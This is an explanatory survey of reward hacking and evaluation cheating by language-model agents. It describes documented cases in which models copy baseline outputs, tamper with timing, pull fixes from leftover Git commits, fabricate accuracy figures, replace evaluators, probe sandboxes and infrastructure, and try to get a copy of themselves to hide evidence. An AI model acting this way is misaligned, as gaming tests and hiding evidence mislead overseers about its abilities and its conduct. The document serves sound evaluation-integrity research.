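# Reward hacking in frontier language models and the role of access to the evaluation

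## What reward hacking is and how an agent is graded

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the evaluator did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. Researchers now use the term for tests as well as training. The problem is most serious with agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line, files or a browser. A model that only answers questions has little besides its answer to work with, whereas an agent has the use of a computer that may hold part of the system that grades it.

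### A graded run, step by step

In a hypothetical task, a small software library has a function that converts written durations into seconds, so that "1h30m" gives 5,400. The function ignores days. The agent is instructed to make it handle them, so that "2d3h" gives 183,600 and every other duration also converts correctly.

A program called the harness prepares the run. It starts a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for the agent to work in, copies the library there, and gives the agent the instruction and some tools. The agent lists the files and finds the function, along with a folder of tests from the library's developers. From these tests, the agent can learn what kind of check will be used to grade its work. The library's version history may also contain the repair that the developers later made, and if the sandbox has an open internet connection, the agent can find public copies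 of that repair.

The agent edits the function, runs the tests it can see and reports that it has finished. The harness collects the edited files and runs the visible tests again, along with a few hidden ones that try other durations. Testing the function means executing it, so the agent's code and the test code run side by side, often within one program. The work and the grading are closer together at this step than at any other. A test runner then writes a report of passes and failures. The grader (the program, model or person that turns the work into a score) reads the report and gives a 1 if every test passed and a 0 otherwise. If the agent's code can write to the report's location, it could affect the grading there too.

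Published evaluations follow the same outline. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs from Python projects, accepts a fix only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the agent's closing message would accept the claim even if there were no reservation.

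Evaluations differ in where the scoring code runs. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional computer tasks, the harness by default copies the agent's files to another machine and scores them there, though some tasks run a verifier on the agent's machine instead. The stated reasons for the default are practical, such as making the scoring code easier to review and being able to re-run it later, but the choice also affects whether the agent can reach that code. Thaman (2026) designed *Reward Hacking Benchmark* to keep the two separate. The agent must put its results in one output folder, and the grader reads only that folder. The grader runs outside the sandbox and recomputes the expected results on hidden data. The benchmark then applies fixed rules to the log of every command, read and write to look for exploitation. Each run is scored separately for correctness and integrity,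 so a run can be both correct and exploitative.

The evaluation surface is everything that affects a score or reveals how the harness arrives at it: tests, answers, grading code, logs, and the tools and services behind them. Evaluation access is an agent's ability to read or influence some part of that surface. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes the problem as a verdict that depends on both the agent's work and whichever parts of the grading the agent can reach.

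### The same flaw in training and in testing

In the duration task, an agent could add a line that returns 183,600 whenever the input is "2d3h", without changing the arithmetic. If the tests include no other duration with days, the agent scores 1 even though the function still fails on "5d". Such tests are weak, meaning that they accept work that does not solve the task even when nobody has tampered with them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) attributes this weakness to compression, because a test suite checks only some of the many requirements in a specification.

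Papers disagree about how much follows from that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". *Optimizing the Score* gives a more careful and, on this point, more convincing account. It argues that a single number can correctly rank every possible submission for a particular task, so problems arise only if the score has a gap and something searches for it. Formal treatments start from the same mismatch. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first mathematical definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. A related term, specification gaming, covers any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who copies homework for the marks and learns nothing. Thaman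 prefers "reward hacking" when the exploit targets the measurement itself.

The harm the hard-coded line does depends on how the score is used. In training, the score is the reward, so the training procedure strengthens whatever produced the line, and the model becomes more likely to special-case the next test it sees. *Optimizing the Score* calls this amplification, a process in which an error that is rare in the starting model can become common in the trained one. In testing, the score doesn't change the model, but whoever reads it wrongly concludes that the model can repair this sort of bug.

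The term reward hacking therefore applies to the second case only by extension from the first. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that a model gets no reward for its results on the tests run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR takes cheating in those tests as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded. A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, objects that this inference goes further than the data supports. It separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces something the developers did not want, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task it has been given. Either can occur without the other. A flawed training reward can produce flattery, which is not cheating on any stated task. Training on documents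 about reward hacking can induce task gaming without any faulty reward, and the post mentions a speculation that sound rewards might teach a persistence that later leads to cheating. The objection is right that a test transcript records what a model did but is not enough to establish which part of its training was responsible.

### Whose intention counts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's AI testing centre. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". For measurement, whether a solution counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent. According to NIST's background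 page to the same work, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule, and it does not matter whether the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was unwelcome.

NIST warns that a result obtained through a loophole may not carry over to real use. It also warns that loopholes make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that does the task as intended scores lower than one that exploits the loophole.

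CAISI's own prompts show why written rules are a poor way to separate cheating from legitimate work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre had never told models not to look up solutions online for one set of hacking puzzles. For another benchmark, it had forbidden them to look up any further information about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code perfectly reasonable. An evaluator who followed only the written rules would therefore have accepted the copied solutions and treated the download as cheating.

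One difficulty with intent is that evaluators do not always share the same one. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without. CAISI had found no clear preferred configuration in the benchmark's documentation.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that an agent takes to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. Like CAISI, AISI does not take the label to imply deceit. AISI's definition includes failed attempts, whereas CAISI's refers to solving the task, and CAISI lists unsuccessful attempts separately. The two definitions therefore produce different counts, and rates from the two bodies are not comparable unless one knows whether each rate includes failed attempts.

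### Five kinds of evaluation access

The least intrusive kind of access is knowing how the grading works. In one of Thaman's runs, a model that had to train and submit a classifier read the script that checks submissions and inferred that the script never loaded the classifier. Such knowledge doesn't change a score by itself, but an agent can use it to identify which parts of its work won't be checked. Designers can't simply withhold all of it. Anthropic advises making everything the grader checks clear from the task description, because competent agents would otherwise fail for lack of a detail.

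Reading answers or tests goes further, because the agent now has hidden data (expected answers or unreleased test cases). CAISI found that agents had come across the solution to one hacking puzzle in a configuration file, where someone had accidentally left it. Designers try to prevent this by keeping hidden data off the agent's machine or out of its workspace. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which a coding agent talks with a simulated user, stores the developers' fix, the tests that decide the result and the acceptance conditions outside the workspace, and blocks the agent's tools from reaching them indirectly.

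A third way an agent can influence its grade is to shape the evidence that the grader reads. Graders inspect files, logs, test reports or a closing message, and the agent writes many of these. The model that had read Thaman's checking script then invented plausible accuracy figures for its report and submitted an empty file in place of the classifier. This passed the automated checks, and only recomputation on hidden data exposed it. The hard-coded 183,600 is another example. Evaluators can limit this access but not eliminate it, because the submission is itself evidence and the agent has to be able to write it.

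Changing the grader or its tools means altering the tests, the scoring code or the software that they rely on. *Who Grades the Agent?* cites a METR test in which a model replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that accepts every submission. Editing a file can change the grade only if the grader uses the edited copy. SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading, so when CAISI saw several models edit those files, the edits had no effect.

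Finally, an agent may reach outside services that hold answers or support the grading. For the duration task, it could find the answer on a public code host that has a newer version of the library. Blocking all network access is a simple fix, but agents often have legitimate reasons to go online, especially to install software. *UserSWE* lets the agent read general technical documentation but forbids it to fetch ready-made fixes for the task from code hosts, package registries, mirrors or caches. It ends a run only if the agent retrieved protected material and used it. Reaching services that support the grading is more serious, because an agent that gets into them has left its task environment. AISI describes one model that ran code on an external service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

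Other authors divide the field by what the agent did. CAISI has two classes, "solution contamination" for improper access to the solution and "grader gaming" for exploiting the scoring. Thaman has six, among them tampering, skipping required steps and attempts to crash the evaluation. Sorting by access instead shows which routes a designer would have had to close. A single run can use several kinds of access, as in the classifier case, where the agent read the script and made up a report. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling distinct mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate. Such a rate would count a model that reads a stray answer file the same as one that rewrites the grader, though they have done very different things. Having access also doesn't mean an agent will use it. The agent needs the capability to notice a route to the score and carry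 it through, and models differ in propensity, meaning how often they take such a route when they could.

### Neighbouring problems

Memorised test data also inflates scores. If a model's training data included a benchmark's questions and answers, the model can recall an answer without looking anything up during the run, so even a well-sealed sandbox can't prevent this. CAISI distinguishes this from solution contamination, which can happen even when a benchmark was published after the model's release and so could not have been memorised.

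Evaluation awareness means that a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. A model that suspects a test might become more scrupulous and avoid the grader entirely. An agent can also exploit a grader without suspecting a test. Thaman's instructions to the models did not mention evaluation or oversight, and the models came across checking scripts and stray metadata during ordinary exploration of their files.

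Honest mistakes are harder to distinguish from reward hacking. If an agent assumes a day is twelve hours long and weak tests miss the error, the score is wrong even though the agent exploited nothing. METR faced a similar ambiguity in a task that allowed only a small set of programming operations. Models often used forbidden operations and scored very well because the scorer was poor at catching them. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break the restriction for a better score or had merely forgotten it, so it left the task out of its list of reward hacking.

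Bad grading can also mark an agent down unfairly. Anthropic mentions tasks whose tests expected a script at a location that the instructions never gave. It also mentions a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grading counted this as a failure.

The definitions differ on another of METR's tasks. Agents working on programming-contest problems often wrongly assumed that their files contained the answers, and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit. They would not count under CAISI's definition, because an agent that finds no answers has not used them to solve the task.

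## What evaluation transcripts show models doing

The agents in METR's programming-contest tasks had already taken several steps of an exploit when they wrote code to read answers that were not there. Transcripts of ordinary evaluation runs show these steps in more detail. The agent gets stuck or spots a shortcut, inspects its environment, forms a belief about how the grading works, tries a way to get the score, and submits. Few runs contain every step, and some agents find nothing to exploit and return to the task.

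### From a stalled attempt to a submission

In many of the documented cases, the model first fails at the task. METR gave o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) and asked for a faster script that behaved the same way. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post that collects such cases, o1-preview tried and failed a few times to speed up the script. It then made the script copy a reference model and add random noise to the copy's weights to simulate the effect of fine-tuning.

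The model that ran code on an external service to try to access AISI's evaluation infrastructure was also stuck, because AISI had accidentally made the task impossible by misconfiguring it. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

An agent that can read the scoring code may cheat without first failing at an honest attempt. In METR's kernel task, the agent must write a fast routine (a kernel) that computes running totals on a graphics chip. The scoring function, which the agent can see, runs METR's baseline solution on random inputs, runs the agent's solution, checks that the outputs match, and gives a better score for a shorter time. In a run from the same collection, OpenAI's o3 immediately decided to copy the baseline's output and return it as its own. In a code comment, it called this a "cheating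 route". The first version crashed on a type error, which o3 fixed on the next try. Later it tampered with the timing so it could record any duration.

Agents that can't see the grading have to look for it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reproduces a run in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a timing bug in the Linux kernel's networking code. The model searched system folders for a newer copy of the source. It then reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that benchmark builders often copy a project as it stood before the repair, and that the repair might still be in the copy. It therefore searched leftover project history, tried the public kernel website (which it could not reach) and checked the package caches. It found nothing and settled on a plan of its own.

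METR (2026) reports that in one task GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

A model's final submission can combine legitimate work with cheating, and a score for the run would reward both. Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speed up a fine-tuning script, and the model made it seven times faster by legitimate means. Further changes broke tests of the script's gradient calculations, and Claude then hard-coded the values needed to pass them.

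All of these are cases that someone thought worth publishing. The collection reports that many of the hacks its author had seen followed failed attempts, but does not say how often this happens. The sequence therefore shows how exploitation can unfold, but measuring its frequency would require counts over whole sets of runs.

### Counts from METR and CAISI

METR's 2025 post on reward hacking reports it in 6 of 24 runs (25%) on the kernel task. That task belongs to RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which o3's overall rate was about 30%. On HCAST, a broader set of tasks for autonomous agents, the rate was under 1%. METR's separate assessment of o3 before its release had pooled the two benchmarks and found attempts at reward hacking in 1% to 2% of runs, a figure that doesn't show how common the behaviour was on some tasks.

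Visible scoring code may explain part of the gap, since o3 could plan its exploit of the kernel task from the scoring function alone. But the benchmarks also differ in content and difficulty, so these counts can't isolate the effect of visibility. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, o3 said it did not.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) searched for cheating in logs that CAISI had collected for other purposes. Three language models read each transcript. They were given a list of the benchmark's known cheating risks, examples of what to count and what to leave out, and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

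The reviewers found few successful cheats. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 solved puzzles on three occasions by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and o3 did so once. The reviewers found no such case for the other nine models. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one run per task, o3 twice used a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not repair the software. One of these tasks was to remove the duplicates that made an internal check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check instead.

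The third benchmark, CVE-Bench, had more loopholes. Its tasks require the agent to use a known software flaw to cause some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive, but the grader checks only for the effect. Five models caused the effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for instance, sent random data to one server until it stopped responding. Several models independently found the loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the design of those tasks mattered at least as much as the tendencies of any one model.

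Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All fourteen models in CAISI's Cybench figures tried to guess a flag on at least one puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. Some models also edited a local copy of a server's code, which CAISI had supplied for testing, presumably to weaken the real server, but this never worked. Calling a guess "cheating" stretches the word, because a stuck human contestant might guess too. A count of cheating attempts depends heavily on choices such as whether to include guesses.

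CAISI warns that its reviewers may have missed cases and that it ran some models more often than others. Its counts also don't account for how many opportunities to cheat each model had. Three lookups by GPT-5 would be a high rate if walkthroughs existed online for only five of the forty Cybench puzzles, but a fairly low one if they existed for all forty. Transcripts show only the opportunities an agent found, so identifying the rest requires a separate search.

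### AISI's rates, and what reviewers miss

AISI used one automated monitor on its own cybersecurity tasks, which also ask the agent to find a flag. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and labels both single actions and whole runs. AISI refined it several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that staff had found by hand. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs, though AISI had prompted none of them to do so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart:

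| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Common attempts to cheat included searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for a leaked answer, and attacking machines other than the target, including the one the model was running on. Some runs used more than one method. These tasks ask for hacking within set limits, so an agent can easily move from permitted to forbidden conduct, and cheating rates may be higher than in tasks such as spreadsheet work.

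AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Its staff also read transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes, and to the best of AISI's knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught. This gives reasonable assurance about the kinds of cheating that AISI's reviewers know how to recognise.

Evaluators sometimes miss exploits. Sakana AI built an agent to speed up code for graphics chips. The checker first ran a reference routine, which left the correct answer in memory, and then ran the agent's routine. The agent produced a routine that computed nothing and reused that memory, so the outputs matched. Sakana did not notice the flaw, and outside researchers found it after the company had released the agent and its code.

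### Fixes left in the project's history

Coding tasks have a particular weakness because of how people build them. Developers usually take a real bug from a public project, copy the whole project, and reset the files to their state before the repair. Git, the standard version-tracking software, stores each saved state as a snapshot called a commit. Gui explains that a reset moves the pointers that mark the current commit but deletes nothing. The later commits, which may include the repair, stay in storage until a clean-up removes them, and the default clean-up keeps recent ones.

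SWE-bench users reported in 2025 that agents were reading commits made after the bug. CAISI then searched its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had done the same. In one run, it searched the history for a string of numbers from the tests and found a later change to related test code. CAISI found no run in which it viewed the official fix. The behaviour was worse with other models and settings. Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, in which one frontier model retrieved the fix rather than working it out in most of its successful runs.

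Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, found the same kind of leak during training. Their method, also called MACO-RL, trains one model on several kinds of agent task at once, and they applied it to mid-sized Qwen models. The transcripts contain three main variants of the leak. On a SWE-bench task for the web framework Django, the model retrieved the fix from Git history and applied it. In CodeWorld, a training set in which agents write whole features for existing software, it copied a finished implementation from a folder of build files. In FeatureBench, a benchmark of similar tasks, it recovered the code from a parallel copy of the source and dealt with the resulting import errors. The models also found code in installation archives and package caches.

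In one early training run, such exploitation occurred in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. An attempt that used a leaked implementation was therefore about three and a half times as likely to be rewarded as the average attempt, and more than five times as likely as an attempt that did not use one. Part of that difference could arise because the leaks were in tasks that were easier even without the leak, but honest solutions to CodeWorld tasks were rare. In the initial screening, a different Qwen model failed all eight tries on 82% of the tasks.

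Zhang and colleagues removed the Git history that exposed fixes, the build files, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel source folders. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them before grading. Most of what they deleted was left over from normal installation and build steps, not put there as an answer key, so a designer who thinks only about hiding the tests can easily overlook it.

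### A testbed with nothing to find

Gui tested what agents do after a designer has closed these routes. He wrote his own harness and gave every model the same tools and instructions. The sandbox was read-only and had no network connection, so agents could examine the code and plan a fix but not edit anything. Gui had removed later commits from the Git history and deleted the leftovers. The 20 tasks came from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, through a private pipeline that shares no tasks with the public benchmarks. Each model tried each task three times.

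Gui sorts the attempts into three levels of severity. The mildest is looking for later commits with Git's normal commands or trying to fetch the fix from the project's website. The next is searching Git's raw storage for commits that no branch points to. The most serious is leaving the project to search the disk for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests, or to probe the limits of the sandbox. He does not count browsing the full history with a routine command or recalling a fix from training data.

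Nearly every model made such attempts, but to very different extents. The table below counts the tasks in Gui's FFmpeg and LLVM results where the behaviour appeared in at least one of the three runs. It leaves out a build failure because, as Gui says, looking through installed packages is ordinary engineering for that task.

| Model | Tasks with any attempt (of 9) | Tasks with a search of Git's raw storage (of 9) |
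|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 | 1 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

The two MiniMax models made attempts on the same number of tasks, but the newer one accessed Git's storage far more often. On the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, the only actions by Kimi K2.7 Code that Gui's scheme would count were package queries on the build failure. Across all 20 tasks, these queries were also the only such actions by Claude Opus 4.8.

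In one of the FFmpeg runs, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the current source. It tried again to confirm that the connection was blocked, looked for later commits in the local copy, and then analysed the code to work out a fix. A grader that saw only the final plan would find nothing wrong with it.

Some of Gui's categories are broad. Listing the system's source folders counts as the highest severity if the agent seems to be looking for a newer copy, which a reader has to infer from the context. His claim that difficulty triggers the attempts has some support, since no model made an attempt on the two most trivial-looking tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. But Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varies between runs. A task that models always fail has no variation, so the measure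 picks out tasks at the edge of a model's ability rather than the hardest ones.

Gui argues that the models learned a shortcut from training environments that leaked answers. The rates in Maco-RL make this plausible, because they show that such leaks occur in training and that using them is rewarded. Gui can't confirm it from his own data, since he compares finished models and has no access to what they trained on. He also concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported in 2025. His sixty clean runs of Opus 4.8 are good evidence for this kind of coding task in this harness, but they don't settle whether the conclusion holds for Claude models in general, because AISI's monitor flagged attempts in 9.1% of Opus 4.7's runs on hacking tasks. Gui did not test OpenAI's GPT models, which were incompatible with his harness.

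### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

When METR asked o3 about a shortcut it had taken, its answer suggested that it knew the behaviour was unwanted. The models AISI questioned did not reliably acknowledge attempting shortcuts, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time. Often a model admitted the action but maintained that the rules allowed it. AISI accepts that some of these cases may have been misunderstandings, and transcripts seldom contain enough information to tell a misunderstanding from an excuse.

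The written reasoning that models produce as they work is a more direct source, but it has gaps. AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Where relevant reasoning did exist, it sometimes showed a model asking itself whether an action would be cheating and then going ahead. Such a passage shows that the model considered the question, but not whether it wanted the score, had picked up a habit in training, or judged that nobody would mind.

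GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR finds this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour, because the company had noticed such incidents through its own monitoring and shared them. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. The concern has some basis, as the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. A falling rate of detected cheating would therefore be hard to interpret from transcripts alone.

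### One model, three time horizons

How an evaluator scores detected cheating can determine the result. METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure.

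Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its 50% horizon then depends on how the evaluator scores the cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 in 10 and the horizon is below 20 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 7 in 10 and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the evaluator excludes the cheating runs, 3 of the remaining 6 are successes and the horizon is about 20 hours.

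GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, as far as METR could detect, at a higher rate than any public model that METR had tested on the same harness, and the three treatments gave wildly different answers:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

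The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Under the usual rule, Sol would rank below Claude Mythos and, according to Transformer, level with Claude Opus 4.6. If the cheating counted as success, the horizon would be nearly seven working weeks, which METR says is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

Each treatment relies on an assumption that no one can check from the transcripts. Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, though a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting them as successes treats skill at exploiting the test as skill at the task. Discarding them assumes that they were much like the other runs. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year. Which runs count as cheating also depends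 on METR's detection, and METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

The usual rule is the most defensible of the three if the aim is to avoid overstating a model's ability, but METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

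## Why exploitation needs both an opening and the skill to use it

The models that guessed flags in CAISI's tests and the agents that looked for non-existent answers in METR's tasks gained nothing, because there was no weakness to exploit. An agent can also miss a real weakness, for example by working beside an exposed answer file that it never notices. These failures suggest that a model can raise its score by an unintended route only if the evaluation contains such a route (an opening) and the model can find and use it (the skill). RL theory supports a version of this claim, but the strength of the claim depends on what counts as an opening.

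### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

In RL theory, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. The true reward measures what the designer wants. A proxy reward is the measure that the designer actually uses, such as the share of tests passed. Each policy has a value under each reward, which is the total reward it earns on average. In their formal definition of reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two available policies, A and B, for which

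proxy value of A > proxy value of B, and true value of A < true value of B.

A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value.

In one example, a robot can clean three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives reward only for cleaning the attic.

| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
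| B: clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

Switching from B to A raises the robot's proxy reward from 0 to 1 but leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two. If the proxy rewards cleaning the bedroom as well as the attic, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, then a plan with a higher proxy reward can't leave the owner with fewer clean rooms. Such a plan must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the only room it can give up in exchange is the kitchen.

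The problem returns when the robot's policy can involve chance. Suppose plan A is to clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, which gives a proxy value and a true value of 0.6. Plan B is to clean the attic with probability 0.5 and always clean the kitchen, which gives a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. Plan A's proxy value is 0.1 higher than plan B's but its true value is 0.9 lower, so a small gain in what the proxy measures can come with a large loss in what it leaves out.

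Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because that smaller set still contains a policy and all its small adjustments. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the theorem applies to their policies.

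The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict. The definition counts any reversed pair of policies, however unlikely the agent is to move between them. For example, a dishwashing proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty. The paper therefore warns that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and offer a different test. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy did. This matches how designers choose proxies, but it would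 miss much of what evaluators call cheating. An agent that cheats only on tasks it would otherwise have failed still solves as many tasks as before, so its true performance hasn't fallen, even though its score is wrong.

### What restricting the available policies changes

The results are more encouraging when the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from. Suppose that the proxy still pays only for the attic, but the robot can only do nothing, clean the attic or clean the whole house. The proxy values are 0, 1 and 1, and the true values are 0, 1 and 3. No pair is reversed, so the same proxy that was hackable is now unhackable. (The robot still has no reason to clean beyond the attic, so an unhackable proxy isn't necessarily a good incentive.)

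Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite list of policies has some useful proxy of this kind, which differs from the true reward without reversing any of its rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small omission in the theorem, which fails if the policies are too alike in a particular geometric sense and always fails for a list of only two. If the true reward ranks one of two policies higher, a proxy can only keep that ranking, reverse it or rank them equally, so it cannot differ in a useful way.

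A sandbox restricts which policies are available to a model. For example, deleting the later commits from a project's history removes every policy that copies the repair from them. A model's limited skill also rules out the policies it can't carry out. Openings and skill can therefore both be understood as conditions on the same set of policies. This interpretation goes beyond the paper's theorems, which take the set as given, but it fits the paper's conclusion that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling how strongly the agent optimises.

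Closing one route doesn't reduce the agent's options to a short finite list, however. The agent can still write any code, with any probabilities, and the impossibility theorem still applies to what remains. Deleting the Git history, for example, removes one reversal but leaves an unknown number of others.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that gaps in an evaluation become harder to avoid as agents gain tools. In their model, good work has many separate qualities, and an evaluation measures only some of them. An agent neglects the unmeasured qualities if its effort is limited and its behaviour depends partly on its score. Each tool adds at least one quality (whether the agent used it properly), and each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more. If every pair interacts, 5 tools give at least 15 qualities and 20 tools give at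 least 210. An evaluator who writes two checks per tool could cover at most two thirds of the qualities for 5 tools and less than a fifth for 20.

They present this as a proof that coverage falls towards zero. The conclusion follows from their assumptions, one of which is that each new quality needs its own share of the evaluator's budget. But a single test of the finished product can catch faults in many interactions at once, so coverage in practice may fall much more slowly than their formula implies.

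### Bad measures and interference with the measurement

A proxy can be wrong from the start, or an agent can make it wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) covers both cases with one model, in which each situation has a true reward and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In a boat-racing game, an agent got a high observed reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but its true reward was low because it lost every race. The model also covers a hypothetical house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, and an agent that takes control of its reward signal and sets it to the maximum.

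Their main negative result is that an agent can't learn the true reward from observed rewards alone if any corruption is possible. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then for every world in which a situation is truly worth r, there is a mirror world in which it is worth 1 − r and a different corruption produces the same observations. Behavior that earns a lot of true reward in one world earns little in the other. The robot can't tell whether the high reward in the shower is false or the shower really is the best place to be. An evaluator who sees only final scores is in a similar position and needs other information, such as hidden data or a transcript.

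In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. They exclude cases in which the agent merely exploits a badly chosen reward. Tampering can affect either the reward function or the information it receives.

They illustrate both with an agent in a small grid world that must bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, certain squares change the reward for each object. The best strategy for a standard agent is to make rocks earn reward as well and then collect everything. In the other version, the reward depends on what the agent's camera sees, and the agent can cover the lens with pictures of diamonds, so the reward function still works as designed but receives false input.

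The language-model cases fall into similar categories. The model that hard-coded 183,600 exploited poorly chosen tests. In the classifier run from Thaman's benchmark, the model falsified the input by giving a working check invented accuracy figures. The model that replaced METR's evaluator with a stand-in changed the reward function itself.

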